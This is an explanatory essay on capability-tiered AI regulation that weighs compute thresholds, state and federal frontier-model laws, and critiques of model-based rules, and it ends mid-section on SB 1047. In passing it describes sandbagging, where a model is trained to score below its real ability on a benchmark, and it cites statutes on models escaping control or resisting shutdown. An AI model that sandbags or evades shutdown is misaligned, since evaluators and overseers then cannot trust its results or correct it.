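# Regulating only the most capable AI models: whether capability tiers are coherent and how they are justified

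## What capability-tiered rules are and where they apply

Capability-tiered regulation puts the heaviest safety duties on the most capable general-purpose AI models, or on the companies that train them, and leaves weaker models under lighter duties or general law. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have enacted such rules since 2024. A bill in the US Congress would set federal rules, and a presidential order of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme. Models in the top tier are usually called "frontier models", and several American statutes and bills use the term for models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

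A rule with a numerical threshold treats similar cases on either side of it differently, which can look odd. Suppose companies A and B each earn $600 million a year and each train a language model with a trillion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers). Engineers estimate the number of operations in such a training run as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training text. Company A trains on 15 trillion tokens and performs about 9 × 10^25 operations, while Company B trains on 18 trillion and performs about 1.08 × 10^26. California's SB 53, which the bill-tracking site GovBuddy reproduces in *SB 53* (2025), requires Company B to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and to send the state periodic summaries of the risks from its own internal use of the model. Company A has none of these duties. The U.S.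 House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill now before Congress, would also require a yearly outside audit of Company B if it had spent $1 billion on AI over the previous three years. It would require nothing of Company A, although three trillion extra tokens seem unlikely to make a safe model dangerous.

California's legislators wrote in their findings that they wanted to alert the public to serious risks from "the very most advanced artificial intelligence systems" while avoiding burdens on smaller companies behind the frontier. They also acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law. The 10^26 threshold may still be sensible today, but the findings contain no evidence that the danger starts there.

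### Engine sizes and proxies

Motorcycle licensing works in a similar way. Many countries restrict new riders to a small engine, often 125 cubic centimetres, because a beginner might go too fast and kill someone. Nobody can measure that risk in advance, so the rule uses engine size as a proxy, an easily measured stand-in that appears on every specification sheet. The rule is under-inclusive because it misses some cases that its purpose covers, such as a 125 tuned to reach motorway speed, which doesn't require a full licence. It is also over-inclusive, since an old 250 that struggles uphill does require one even though the rule's purpose doesn't cover it.

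AI law uses training compute much as motorcycle licensing uses engine size. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), and a developer can estimate it before training begins. The American texts count the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other significant modification by the developer, so a developer can't avoid the rules by stopping just below the threshold and finishing the training later. None of them counts inference compute, the computation a trained model uses while it answers or acts, even though more of it often improves the results. Motorcycle licensing has a similar problem with electric models, which have no cylinders and so need another measure, such as kilowatts.

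A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which testers score a model. It comes closer to measuring what the law is meant to regulate, but it costs more to run, and the score depends on how hard testers try to draw out the model's abilities. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run or alter the model and the developer cannot recall it. Alterations can make the model more capable than it was when it was classified. Rules for frontier models bind the developer, unlike a motorcycle licence, which binds the rider.

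The definitions in the FRONTIER Act measure operations, revenue and spending, which are proxies for capability, though Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that the bill would set obligations according to what a system can do.

### The rules in December 2026

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's statute. It has the same compute threshold, the same revenue test and a nearly identical definition of catastrophic risk, and adds a registration duty. The governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has a similar statute, SB 315. Rep. Lori Trahan co-wrote the federal FRONTIER Act, and her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists the three state statutes as closely related laws that the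 bill aims to displace.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has drafted a federal bill that would regulate the company and its competitors; Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises it. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) set out the terms of the executive order of 2 June 2026, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*.

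| Rule | Trigger | Who it covers | Main duties | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, top tier for general-purpose models | Presumption of "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP of training compute; Annex XIII lists other criteria, including benchmark results and numbers of users | Providers of models with systemic risk | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Binding; these duties began in August 2025 | The Act, Articles 51 and 55 and Annex XIII |
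| California SB 53 | Training compute above 10^26 operations | Frontier developers; "large" ones have annual revenue above $500 million | All: a transparency report with each new model; reports of critical safety incidents. Large: also a published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | In force since January 2026 | GovBuddy |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | Much as in California, with incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also register and share the cost of oversight | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | New York State Legislature |
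| FRONTIER Act, base tier | Training compute above 10^26 operations | All frontier developers | Transparency report with each new model; incident reports within 72 hours | Bill, introduced July 2026, under revision | U.S. House of Representatives |
| FRONTIER Act, large tier | As above, plus revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Large frontier developers | Base duties, plus a published safety framework, a yearly independent audit and registration | As above | U.S. House of Representatives |
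| FRONTIER Act, very large tier | As above, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending over 36 months | Very large frontier developers | All lower duties, plus continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation | As above | U.S. House of Representatives |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Very large training runs, plus more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending (figures from Anthropic's June 2026 framework) | The largest developers | Test for serious risks, publish safety plans, report incidents, accept regular outside review | Private draft, shared with members of Congress | Baker Botts |
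| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | A classified benchmark of cyber capability | Developers of "covered frontier models" | None compulsory; developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before wider release | In effect; participation is voluntary | Levi and colleagues |

The state laws and the FRONTIER Act share a narrow purpose. Both state laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few kinds of conduct: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or escape from the control of its developer or user. The FRONTIER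 Act adds cyber weapons. All three exclude information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form. This definition limits how far the laws can be criticized for covering too few models. A small model that helps fraudsters rob ten thousand pensioners one at a time does real harm, but these laws are not meant to prevent that kind of harm, so leaving it out is not a flaw in where they set the threshold.

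The compute threshold determines only which developers enter the tier. Once inside, a large developer must describe its own capability thresholds, explain how it assesses its models against them, and apply safeguards that depend on the results. If a model trained with more than 10^26 operations is harmless, its developer mainly faces testing and paperwork. This design softens over-inclusion but does nothing about under-inclusion, because developers below the compute threshold don't have to test at all.

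The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days on a preliminary determination. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, this power applies to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. It does not apply to a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, however strong the evidence that the model is dangerous. Anthropic's draft would require the same decision to go through a federal judge.

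Frontier developers are further divided by their finances. In California, a frontier developer with revenue below $500 million has to publish little more than its contact details and a model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions. Both California and New York also require such a developer to report critical safety incidents to the state, but the civil penalties in New York's act (up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones) apply only to large developers. The federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, counts spending as well as revenue. A laboratory that had spent $2 billion on AI over three years and earned $60 million in all would be large under the bill but not in California. Rep. Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, defended the bill's tiers by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte,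 Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports.

A few proposals name the feared capability directly instead of using compute as a proxy for it. The executive order does this for hacking, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar in September 2026, does it for superintelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence by abilities such as speeding up AI research, entering secured systems without authorisation, and continuing to operate when a human tries to shut the system down. Under such a definition, someone has to prove that a particular model has the ability, which a compute threshold doesn't require.

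The federal proposal could change quickly. The FRONTIER Act was introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to two House committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Democrats then won both chambers in November, and a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says Trahan is reworking the text and may advance it without Rep. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced it. The current bill lapses if it has not passed when the new Congress convenes in January. At state level, Utah's HB 286, which had the same 10^26 and $500 million thresholds, died in the state Senate after a White House office called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Its sponsor reportedly plans to bring it back (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

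### What reaches models below the line

A model under a threshold is usually still subject to other laws. The RAISE Act states that its duties apply in addition to those under other laws. The FRONTIER Act would preserve laws of general application, state rules for those who deploy or use AI, laws that protect minors, and state procurement rules.

Criminal law applies to the misuse of AI regardless of the model's capability or training compute. The June order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing federal statutes that include those on computer intrusion and wire fraud. Civil liability generally doesn't depend on training compute either, and someone harmed by a carelessly made product can sue whatever the size of the model. Two bills in Congress described by Crowell & Moring, the AI Agent Accountability Act and Trahan's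 CLAIM Act, would extend that liability by creating grounds for suing over hacking by AI agents.

Other rules depend on how a system is used. The EU AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, and these duties can apply to small specialised models as well as very large ones. The Act also has a lighter tier for general-purpose models below the systemic-risk threshold. Some American states have considered rules for companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decision-making (ZwillGen, 2025). Developers of models below the frontier can also have duties. California already required developers that offer generative AI systems to Californians to post documentation about the systems' training data, with no compute threshold such as 10^26 operations.

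These laws cover much of the harm a weak model can do to an individual customer, job applicant or victim of fraud. But many of them apply after the harm has occurred, or address something other than mass casualties. A prosecutor can charge a person who used a model to attack a hospital network, but the intrusion statute does not require the model's developer to have checked beforehand whether the model could help with such an attack. The main duties a developer avoids by staying below the American threshold are to check for such risks in advance and to report what it finds.

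### Three tests of coherence

People who call a tier incoherent may have quite different faults in mind, so it helps to put three questions separately.

In the American texts, the reason for the rule is catastrophic capability, and the threshold is set by training compute. For the threshold to fit that reason reasonably well, models above it need only be markedly more likely to be dangerous than models below it. Companies A and B are not evidence for or against the threshold, because any threshold has cases just above and just below it. A large number of dangerous models below the threshold would be strong evidence against it, as would the same danger steadily appearing at lower levels of compute.

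Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act requires the responsible official at the Commerce Department to set thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, with attention to advances in algorithmic efficiency. Better algorithms produce the same capability from less compute, which is a reason to lower the thresholds, but the section authorises the official only to raise them. California also has no quick remedy for outdated thresholds. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes amendments to SB 53 that excluded models below the compute threshold and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer. The legislature instead gets an annual report with recommendations. The European Commission, by contrast, can amend its threshold by delegated act, without a new statute.

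Are the errors on each side tolerable? A rule can track its purpose quite well on average and still fail here, if the few cases it misses are ruinous or the many it catches are expensive. A simple inequality shows what is at stake. Let c be the cost of the duties to a developer, H the harm from an incident, and Δp the amount by which the duties lower its probability. The duties are worth their cost when

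Δp × H > c.

If H is $1 billion, the floor for catastrophic property damage in the statutes, then reducing the probability of an incident by 0.001 is worth $1 million. That is at most 0.1% of the AI spending of a developer in the FRONTIER Act's large tier, which has spent at least $1 billion over three years. For a university spin-off with $5 million in the bank, it is a fifth of its money. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why a legislature would hesitate to impose the same duties on both. H does not shrink with the size of the company, since a pathogen kills as many people whoever trained the model that helped to make it. An exemption for the spin-off therefore has to rest on a small Δp. It assumes that a cheaper model is so unlikely to cause such an incident that the duties would prevent almost nothing, which is an empirical claim that can go out of date.

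A gap in one statute does little damage if another statute fills it, so a tier should be judged together with the law around it. General law covers fraud, discrimination and ordinary hacking fairly well, but it is much weaker where someone needs to examine a model before release. A state could fill that gap with a lower tier of its own, if the federal bill allows it. As introduced, section 9 bars states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in transparency about catastrophic risk from frontier AI, in independent auditing, and in incident reporting. Read narrowly, the bar applies only to frontier models and leaves states free to regulate below 10^26. Read broadly, it would stop any state from newly requiring a safety plan from Company A, and the federal act would not require one either. Trahan's outline of 19 November would instead make the federal law a minimum, so that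 more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The outcome will depend on the wording of the full text, which her office had not released by 29 November, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports.

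## The case for special rules for the most capable models

The argument for a top tier predates the statutes that now contain one. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed that governments set safety standards for "frontier AI", require its developers to register and report, and make sure that they comply. It defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models (general-purpose models trained on broad data) that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The definition covers models that only might be dangerous because many of the proposed duties would apply before anyone knew whether a model was.

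In a footnote they mentioned 10^26 operations as an amount that probably exceeded every training run up to 2023. They did not offer it as an estimate of where danger begins. The same number later appeared in American law.

The paper's 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies that such rules would bind. A tier that exempts smaller developers would be a poor way for large companies to keep out their rivals, though a reader might suspect them of that motive.

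### Five premises

Two later papers defended the use of training compute in particular: Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, and Pistillo and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Taken together, the three papers support this argument:

1. Dangerous abilities that no earlier model had will appear first in the most capable general-purpose models.
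2. People know least about what those models can do, and that includes the people who build them.
3. Some of the possible harms are too large, or too hard to undo, for a government to wait until they happen.
4. Only a few wealthy companies train such models, so the rules burden few developers.
5. Early scrutiny gives everyone else time to prepare before cheaper models gain the same abilities.

Governments should therefore place safety duties on the developers of the most capable models that they do not place on other developers.

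The claim that new dangers appear first in the most capable models rests mainly on scaling laws. These are measured patterns in which a model's loss, roughly its error rate on the task it trains on, falls as training compute rises. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on practical tasks. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 essay in Transformer, adds that the frontier language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. The essay was written after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill with a compute threshold. It is about "anticipated" risks, which arise from abilities that models lack today but may gain soon.

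The claim covers only general-purpose models. Anderljung and colleagues leave narrow models out of their definition because the developer of a dangerous one usually intends or foresees the harm, and so is easier to hold liable. This reasoning doesn't fit MegaSyn very well, because the tool's ordinary purpose was to design drug molecules. Pistillo and colleagues recount that after someone reversed its goal so that it searched for poisons, it proposed tens of thousands of them in less than six hours.

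Developers can predict a model's loss fairly well before training, but they cannot reliably predict what the model will be able to do. Early versions of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication. According to Pistillo and colleagues, scores jumped well above chance once training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations. Sceptics attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, in which a model that gets four digits of a five-digit answer right earns nothing. Defenders reply that danger is often all-or-nothing too, since a self-driving car either crashes or doesn't. This reply only partly succeeds, because a smoother measure might still let forecasters predict the jump. Heim and Koessler accept this but add that finding the right smooth measure is hard.

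Users also discover abilities after release. They found, for example, that a language model often solves problems better if the user asks it to reason step by step. Anderljung and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that a developer has to deploy a model to a million people to discover some of the things it can do. If so, people know least about the newest and strongest models, because millions of users have already explored last year's best models. A new small model is also unexplored, but it will probably do little that an older and stronger model hasn't already done.

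The premise about severe harm explains why the duties have to apply before any harm occurs. For most products, courts can make the seller pay after an injury. This works badly when the damage exceeds everything the seller owns. A developer with $600 million in annual revenue could not pay for $10 billion of damage, and no payment could reverse a pandemic. A developer also can't recall a model once its parameters are public. Meta announced its LLaMA model in February 2023 and let researchers apply for access to the parameters, and within a week users had posted them on several websites against Meta's terms. Anderljung and colleagues also argue that rules for sensitive sectors would miss some of the gravest risks. Under such rules, a regulator can inspect a power company that uses a model, but a criminal who downloads the same model would ignore them.

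The evidence that few companies would bear the burden goes out of date faster. On its web page for the 2023 paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, the Centre for the Governance of AI expected a frontier model to cost upwards of hundreds of millions of dollars in compute, so the rules would reach only a "handful" of companies. Heim and Koessler give a lower figure of about $70 million for a run of 10^26 operations, though it covers only chip rental for the final run, at a price they call optimistic. They also cite research finding that the computation a dollar buys from machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that pace, the $70 million run of mid-2024 would cost about $35 million by late 2026. A threshold based on compute alone therefore reaches developers with less money as time passes, which is one reason to add a test of revenue, as California has done, or of cost. The amended SB 1047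 would have covered a model only if its training compute also cost more than $100 million.

Pistillo and colleagues hope that responsible development at the frontier will let people understand new abilities, and build defences where necessary, before those abilities spread. Whether there is enough time depends on how long the defences take to build and how quickly the abilities spread. Suppose testers discover that a new model can break into a common type of hospital software, and cheap models can do the same 12 months later. If hospitals need nine months to replace the software, they can finish before the cheap models catch up. If they need three years, they will be exposed for two years, which is still a year less than if they had started when the cheap models caught up. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues wrote that other developers commonly reproduced or improved on a new result within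 one to two years.

### What the conclusion cannot do without

The conclusion has two halves: developers of the most capable models get special duties, and everyone else is spared them.

The case for special duties depends on the claims that new dangers appear first in frontier models and that the harm is too grave to wait for. If new dangers appeared just as often in small models, the tier would be in the wrong place. If the harms were modest and reversible, courts could deal with them afterwards, as they do with defective products. The case could hold without the claims about regulators' ignorance and the cost of the rules. A government that knew exactly which models were dangerous would still want to regulate them, and could do so directly instead of presuming danger from size. If hundreds of companies trained frontier models, the rules would cost more in total, but a large enough expected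 harm would still justify them.

Exempting less capable models requires a further argument, because an ability that first appears at the frontier may later be found in models behind it. A model that could help someone make a pathogen in 2026 would be no safer in 2028 just because better models existed by then. The exemption makes sense only if defences have caught up, if weaker models remain incapable, or if the burden of the duties would outweigh the harm they prevent. The premise about time to prepare is therefore necessary to justify the exemption unless one of the last two conditions holds.

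The premises also give conflicting reasons for where to set the threshold. Ignorance about what new models can do is a reason to raise it as the frontier advances, so that regulators concentrate on whatever is new. The writer in Transformer proposes raising it again if tests of the next generation find nothing dangerous. But if the concern is the severity of possible harm, there is reason to keep the threshold where testers first found danger, or to lower it as better algorithms produce the same ability from less compute. Anderljung and colleagues foresaw this change in the threshold's purpose. They wrote that once regulators have identified some dangerous systems, regulators can also identify training runs that are likely to produce similar abilities without reaching the state of the art.

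The EU AI Act leans towards the moving frontier. It refers to capabilities that match or exceed those of "the most advanced" general-purpose models, which Heim and Koessler read as a target that moves over time. California and New York instead wrote a fixed number into their statutes, and that number will cover a growing share of new models as training runs get larger.

The case also depends on the duties working, a premise that usually goes unstated. If the tests miss the danger, or a developer finds it and releases the model anyway, the tier will prevent nothing even if all five numbered claims are true.

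### Why compute

A government that accepts the argument still has to decide which models count as the most capable. Compute became the usual criterion largely for practical reasons.

A developer can estimate training compute in advance, so Company B knows before it starts that it will cross 10^26 operations, and can secure its computers before there is a model to steal. A test of abilities comes too late for that because it requires an existing model. If the law relied on such a test, a company planning a product also wouldn't know whether the law would apply.

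Outsiders can check how much computation a training run used without seeing the model's design or training data. Cloud companies already count chip-hours to bill their customers. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would take 10,000 such chips about a year, which would be hard to hide from the data centre's owner.

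A developer that stays below a compute threshold also gives up capability, because less compute produces a less capable model if the algorithms and design stay the same. A benchmark threshold is easier to dodge, because a developer can train a model to do badly on the test while keeping the ability it is meant to measure. This is a form of sandbagging, or scoring below one's real ability.

Developers can evade compute thresholds too. Pistillo and colleagues note that they could shift some of their spending from training to inference, move data centres to less regulated countries, or find "creative ways" to account for their compute. Better algorithms can also bring models below the threshold by making them more efficient, though Heim and Koessler don't regard this as evasion because the improvements come from gradual progress in the field.

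Defenders of compute also disagree with some legislators about what to count. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, partly because fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) usually added only about 1% to the total when they wrote. The American texts count fine-tuning as well. The writer in Transformer worried in 2024 that models such as OpenAI's o1 were making training compute less decisive, and suggested counting reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or even inference compute. The broader American count now looks better than Heim and Koessler's.

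Heim and Koessler compared compute with the main alternatives in what they call a first-pass ranking. "Effective compute" in the table means training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

| Measure | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention | Available before development? | Can outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High |
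| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No | Medium |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium |

Training compute rates well in every column except correlation with risk. The ratings are the judgments of two researchers, and the one for correlation with risk is the most disputed. Sara Hooker, who co-wrote the 2023 paper with 23 others, questioned in 2024 whether training compute is a good proxy for risk, and Heim and Koessler were partly replying to her.

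### A filter for scrutiny

Defenders of compute thresholds claim less for them than critics often suppose. Heim and Koessler call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Compute predicts loss, loss predicts ability, and ability predicts risk, but each prediction is imprecise. If, for illustration, each link has a correlation of 0.8 and the errors are independent, the correlation between compute and risk is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, and compute accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. That is too weak a basis for banning a model, but it may be enough for deciding which models to examine first.

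Heim and Koessler conclude more generally that a crude measure should trigger only cheap and provisional duties, such as notifying a regulator and testing the model, and that expensive or final duties should depend on a better measure, such as the results of those tests. They accept a few precautions based on compute alone, if a company can drop them after showing that they are unnecessary. Pistillo and colleagues likewise describe a compute threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

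Other regulators already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and carries out a fuller assessment only if it does. The EU AI Act lets a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk even if its training compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP. California's statute, which ties a large developer's safeguards to the developer's own assessments, also fits the principle reasonably well.

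Newsom suggested after his veto that the state might instead evaluate a system's actual risks, regardless of its cost or compute. The Transformer essay objects that someone must still choose which systems to evaluate. Testing every new model for dangerous abilities would mean thousands of slow, expensive evaluations, most of them on models that almost certainly lack those abilities, and start-ups could least afford them. This is a good objection to testing every model to the same depth, but a weaker one to giving smaller models a short, cheap test, which the essay doesn't consider.

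None of these writers wants every AI rule to depend on compute. Heim and Koessler say that most should not, including those on discrimination, copyright and civil liability. The writer in Transformer accepts that compute thresholds are poorly suited to addressing racial bias or sexual imagery made without consent.

### The economics of exemptions

Legislatures were exempting small businesses from costly rules long before anyone regulated AI. Bradford's *Does Size Matter?* explains the economics. Some compliance costs, such as paying a lawyer to read the rule, are fixed, so they weigh more heavily on a small firm. The benefits of regulation generally grow with the size of the firm, so below some size the fixed cost exceeds the benefit.

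For an AI model, the benefit depends on expected harm, p × H, where p is the probability of an incident. If a rule prevents a share r of that harm, the earlier test (Δp × H > c) becomes

r × p × H > c.

Suppose a rule costs $1 million per model and prevents 20% of the expected harm. A frontier model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 billion in harm has an expected harm of $10 million. The rule prevents $2 million of it and is worth the cost. A weak model with a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of the same disaster has an expected harm of $10,000, so the rule would cost $1 million to prevent $2,000 in harm. The rule breaks even when the chance of the disaster is 1 in 2,000.

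If a weak companion chatbot that could never cause a disaster has 5 million users and does each of them $4 of harm on average, its expected harm is $20 million. A rule that prevents a fifth of that harm saves $4 million, at the same cost of $1 million. On these figures, the rule saves more than it costs for any such chatbot with more than 1.25 million users. The reasoning that supports a top tier also supports a second trigger based on number of users.

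Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with the number of users to catch the most widely used models. European law already has triggers based on user numbers. Annex XIII of the AI Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, and the Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks. But a trigger based on user numbers would have to impose different duties. A search for pathogen-making skills prevents none of the chatbot's $4 harms, so r is zero for that duty. Developers also usually learn how many users a model has only after releasing it, so such a trigger can't govern training.

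These calculations assume that the probabilities are known, but the case for a top tier began with the fact that nobody knows them. A regulator can still apply the rule to groups of models. Suppose developers release 2,000 models a year, of which ten are above the threshold. Covering all of them costs $2 billion, while covering only the top ten costs $10 million. Extending coverage to the other 1,990 would be worth the cost only if their separate chances of causing a $10 billion disaster added up to about 1, or one expected disaster a year, which is a strong argument for exempting them. But if the disaster would do $1 trillion of harm, the chances would need to add up to only about 1%, an average of 1 in 200,000 per model. Few people could say with much confidence that the true figure is lower.

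The simple rule also treats each firm's output as fixed. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, models firms that can change their output to qualify for an exemption. In his model, each unit of output does some harm under regulation and more without it, and the rule applies only to firms whose output exceeds a threshold. The most efficient firms produce well above the threshold and comply. The least efficient produce the same small amount they would without regulation. Firms in between limit their output to the largest exempt amount.

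This bunching can reduce or increase total harm. Suppose a regulated firm makes 100 units that do $2 of harm each, and that unregulated units do $3 of harm each. If the firm becomes exempt by cutting production to 50 units, total harm falls from $200 to $150. If it becomes exempt by cutting only to 80 units, harm rises to $240. A similar tradeoff could arise if a developer cut a planned run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations to 9.9 × 10^25. The smaller model might be slightly less dangerous, but the cut is only 10%, so the lost testing would probably matter more.

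Kaplow also finds that higher compliance costs do not necessarily justify a higher exemption threshold. If unregulated output does enough harm, it can be best to exempt no firms, however expensive compliance is. Exempt firms can also cause a disproportionate share of the harm, because harmful activity moves to them. Kaplow cites evidence that American manufacturers shifted production to new small plants, which inspectors rarely visited, and that this contributed to worse air quality.

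He adds that fines and lawsuits tend to deter small firms less, because they often cannot pay and have less reputation to lose. Defenders of a top tier mostly leave weaker models to general law, but a start-up with $5 million in the bank can lose no more than that in court, whatever damage its model does.

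## The case that harm depends on use, not on the model

Many critics of capability tiers argue that a model does no harm until someone gives it users, data, tools and a task. A hospital that lets a small program decide which patients see a doctor first could endanger more people than a restaurant that writes its menus with the most capable model on the market. Yet only the developer of the restaurant's model would have duties under California's and New York's frontier AI laws.

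Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, published a version of this argument in 2024, as did Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and California governor Gavin Newsom. None of the four has ended up asking for rules on uses alone.

### Systems with many parts

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) called compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She had co-written *Frontier AI Regulation* a year earlier, and at the time of the essay she led the research lab of Cohere, a language model developer. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* turned her essay into a primer for policymakers.

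Hooker objects that a compute count covers one model, whereas people mostly interact with systems. A customer-service product may pass each request through several models in turn. If it uses six models that each took 2 × 10^25 operations to train, the total of 1.2 × 10^26 exceeds the American threshold, but each model falls below it. She found no guidance in the 2024 policies on whether to add up the models' training compute.

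Users can also make a finished model more dangerous without further training. They can connect it to a search tool that supplies recent information, or paste sensitive biological data into a long prompt. Safety training makes a model less dangerous, but a compute threshold reflects neither effect. Two models trained with the same number of operations fall in the same tier even if only one had safety training.

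Hooker's evidence that small models were catching up is weaker than it looks. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, with 176 billion, but BLOOM was not the strongest large model of 2024. On a public leaderboard, the average best score of models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. That leaderboard measures general ability, though, not whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

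Her example from biology is harder for defenders of compute thresholds to answer. A 2023 White House order set a separate, lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. One model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded it by a factor of six, but in her view it did not clearly pose more risk than earlier models. A developer could also avoid this threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set.

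These are mostly reasons to measure models better. Hooker proposed a threshold that adjusts each year to catch a fixed percentage of new models, and a risk index built from several measures. Under her proposal, a regulator would still sort models into tiers. According to Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (2026), her later essay, *On the slow death of scaling*, returns to the gap between predicting loss and predicting abilities. That gap casts doubt on compute as a proxy, but it doesn't favour rules on uses over better rules on models.

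### What a model cannot see

In *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it.

A phishing email tricks someone into opening a harmful link, but its text may be only a polite reminder about a deadline. The harm is in the linked web page, which is not part of the model's input. A developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences to be where the attack arrives, such as email scanners and lists of blocked addresses.

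They extend the argument to disinformation and biological weapons. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. A would-be bioterrorist would mostly ask questions about ordinary laboratory work, so a model that refused them all would be useless to biologists.

The phishing example is the most convincing of these, because even a more intelligent model could not see the missing web page. The biological example is less convincing, because models differ greatly in how much they help with laboratory work. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that this work was the hard part of making pathogens and that the information was already online. A company can also review hundreds of questions from one account, which they agree is much easier than judging each question as it arrives.

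They say the claim is mainly about deliberate misuse and applies less strongly to accidents. They also accept that developers should train models to refuse some requests whatever the context, including requests for sexual images of children.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, leaves more room for rules about models. They still oppose "nonproliferation", which means using controls on models to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. They expect it to delay that spread by a few months at most, because open-weight models follow the frontier so closely. They prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand an attack and recover from it. But they regard voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild intervention that could give defenders time to prepare, and they say both camps support transparency and auditing.

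They have also become more worried about hacking. In 2024 they rated the added risk from open models in automated vulnerability detection as low. By 2026 they thought AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders and put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

### The veto of SB 1047

California's SB 1047 had a threshold of 10^26 operations in addition to its $100 million cost test. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe the bill's two main parts. The first would have required developers to submit plans for testing and reducing the risk of "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The second would have required them to take reasonable care to avoid such harms, and the attorney general could have sought damages if they failed to do so and such harm resulted.

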